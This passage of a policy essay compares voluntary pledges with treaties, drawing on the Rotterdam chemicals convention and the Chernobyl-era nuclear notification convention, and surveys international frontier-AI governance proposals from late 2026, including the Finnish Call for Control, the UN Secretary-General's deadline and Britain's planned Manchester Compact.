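The duty was also modest. The Convention lets each country decide which chemicals to import and requires exporters to respect that decision, but it doesn't ban any chemical itself. A government that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every source and stop making it at home. This rule reassured exporting countries that no government would use the procedure to protect a domestic manufacturer.

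The European Community had made prior informed consent compulsory for its own exporters in 1992, so a treaty would put their foreign competitors under the same rule. Pesticide manufacturers had also come to accept the procedure after resisting it, probably in part because one international procedure was easier to follow than dozens of national ones.

Becoming a treaty had drawbacks. Under the voluntary procedure, one country's ban could be enough to start the process for a chemical. The Convention normally requires bans or severe restrictions in two different regions, and every party must agree before a chemical can be listed. A few countries have used the requirement for unanimous agreement to keep chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, off the list for years. Governments did not create a committee to deal with non-compliance until 2019, and they had to do it by a vote because they could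 not all agree. The United States signed the Convention in 1998 but never ratified it.

An AI treaty could more easily copy the method of turning a voluntary procedure into a compulsory one than the import controls themselves. Customs officials can turn back a drum of pesticide, but anyone can download a published model. Notices of serious incidents would be a more promising start. Governments could name contact points, agree on a form and exchange notices voluntarily for a few years, and a later treaty could make the notices compulsory.

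### How duties reach companies under a treaty

When a pledge becomes a treaty, states become the parties and companies are no longer signatories. Companies can usually attend meetings only as observers, without a vote. A company that helped write the pledge may therefore have less say in the treaty than a small country that ignored the pledge.

The duty then reaches companies through national law. Under the Rotterdam Convention, for instance, each party must take legal or administrative measures to make its exporters respect other countries' import decisions. An EU regulation imposes this requirement on European companies, so a German exporter that ships a chemical to a country that has refused it breaks EU law and faces a German penalty. The exporter has no duty to the other parties to the Convention, so if Germany failed to enforce the rule, they would have to complain to Germany or the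 EU.

Under this arrangement, a company can't withdraw just by announcing it, as X could with the disinformation code. To escape its obligations, it would have to move its business, persuade legislators to repeal the law, or persuade its government to leave the treaty. A state can withdraw from the Rotterdam Convention, but only with a year's notice.

A treaty doesn't bind states that don't join it. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States or China would leave most leading developers with no treaty-based duties at home. They would still have to obey the laws of the member countries where they sell their services, as American companies already do with the EU's AI Act.

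### Why company practice does not make customary law

Some rules of international law bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Publishing safety frameworks would not become a customary rule of this kind, even if every AI developer did it for twenty years.

The International Law Commission's sixteen conclusions of 2018 set out the accepted method for identifying customary law. A customary rule requires a general practice that is accepted as law, meaning that those who follow it do so out of a sense of legal right or obligation. The relevant practice is mainly that of states and, in some cases, international organisations. Under conclusion 4, the conduct of other actors doesn't help form a customary rule, though it may be relevant in assessing what states do. The Commission's commentary counts transnational corporations among these actors.

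Company practice could still contribute indirectly to a customary rule. If many governments responded to it by requiring frameworks in national law, their statutes would count as state practice. A customary rule would also require evidence that governments passed those statutes because they believed international law required it, rather than because they thought it good policy. A pledge that is explicitly voluntary is evidence against such a belief.

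### Whether pledges prepare treaties or delay them

The best argument that pledges help produce treaties is that they let governments test a procedure and agree on vocabulary while the stakes are low. The Rotterdam Convention supports this, and the move from guidelines to treaty was even faster in nuclear safety. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on what a country should tell its neighbours after a release of radioactive material. The Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing for two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. That summer, experts turned the guidelines into a treaty text in about four weeks. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, and it came into force in October.

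Governments had done little with the guidelines before the Chernobyl accident, and might never have used them without it. But when ministers suddenly wanted a treaty, the guidelines gave them a ready draft. A technology pledge that nobody seems to be using could be valuable in the same way, provided that its wording is precise enough for a lawyer to reuse.

The opposite argument is that a pledge satisfies enough people to reduce the pressure for binding law. Forests are a standard example. Governments at Rio in 1992 failed to agree on a forest treaty and instead adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. They agreed on another non-binding text in 2007, and there is still no global forest treaty. In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed voluntary guiding principles on business and human rights. When it voted in 2014 to start negotiating a treaty, the United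 States and European members objected, partly on the grounds that it would distract from the principles. More than ten years of talks followed without an agreed text. The UN talks on private security have also been slow.

These cases are weaker evidence that voluntary texts delay treaties than they seem, because governments that reject a treaty will prefer a voluntary text. The principles on forests may have been a result of disagreement over a treaty, in which case blocking them would not have produced one. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues are more direct evidence of a causal effect, since modest voluntary programmes reduced people's support for strict regulation. However, the experiments concerned domestic rules rather than treaties.

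Efforts to reach an international agreement may be delaying AI legislation in Britain. In December 2026 Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. If the international talks are slow, British developers could go without a dedicated law while the government waits for a text that may not be binding.

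The chemicals case contained elements of both. The voluntary procedure for prior informed consent introduced in 1989 may have postponed demands for a treaty by several years. But governments had dropped even the voluntary version in 1985, so a treaty was unlikely to pass soon. The Rio summit also helped by giving governments a date to aim for. A pledge with a fixed date for deciding whether to make it binding would be harder to use as a permanent substitute for binding law.

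### Proposals for international AI rules in late 2026

Three proposals were on the table by December 2026, and none was yet a draft treaty.

| Proposal | Form | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Political statement by leaders and ministers | The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India and all companies |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November 2026 | Request to governments for a framework within a year | No signatories so far, because there is no text to sign |
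| Manchester Compact, planned for the 2027 G20 | Not settled; G20 declarations are normally non-binding | Most of the world's states, unless Britain invites them |

#### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

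The signatories themselves promise almost nothing. The first request is also slightly odd, because only legislators, not companies, can make testing mandatory for others. The leaders who signed could have promised to introduce such laws in their own countries.

The Finnish page lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The absence of the United States and China matters most, since most of the leading developers are there. The call remains open to other leaders, so not having signed by September doesn't prove lasting opposition. France, for example, launched its own Paris Call seven weeks later.

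#### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can propose such a framework but can't impose it. It could be anything from a treaty to a General Assembly resolution, though a resolution would generally not bind states.

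A resolution by November 2027 is realistic. A treaty by then would be exceptional but possible, as the nuclear convention shows. The governments negotiating that convention started with agreed guidelines and wanted only a duty to share information. Independent oversight of AI developers is a much larger demand, and the Trump administration said at New Delhi that it rejected global governance of AI.

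An AI treaty already exists, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than limits on frontier models. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, after about two years of negotiation, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Each party can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures. This compromise suggests how hard it would be to agree on strict duties for developers.

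#### The Manchester Compact

Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Burnham presents the country as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China. He had named the proposed AI agreement by 30 November, when he told MPs that the world was approaching a "tipping point" on AI, according to *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The British government wants the agreement to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

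The G20 includes the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, which are all missing from the Call for Control. Only five of the 20 countries on the Finnish list belong to the G20. However, the G20 works by consensus and cannot make law. A compact acceptable to both the United States and China may contain little more than the principle that humans should stay in control, and a breach of that principle would be hard to prove.

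Incident disclosure is the part of the compact most likely to become binding law. Britain could ask G20 members to name a contact point, agree on what counts as a serious incident and start exchanging notices before the summit. Companies would not need to sign anything, because each government could collect the reports under its own law, as California already does for a narrow class of incidents.
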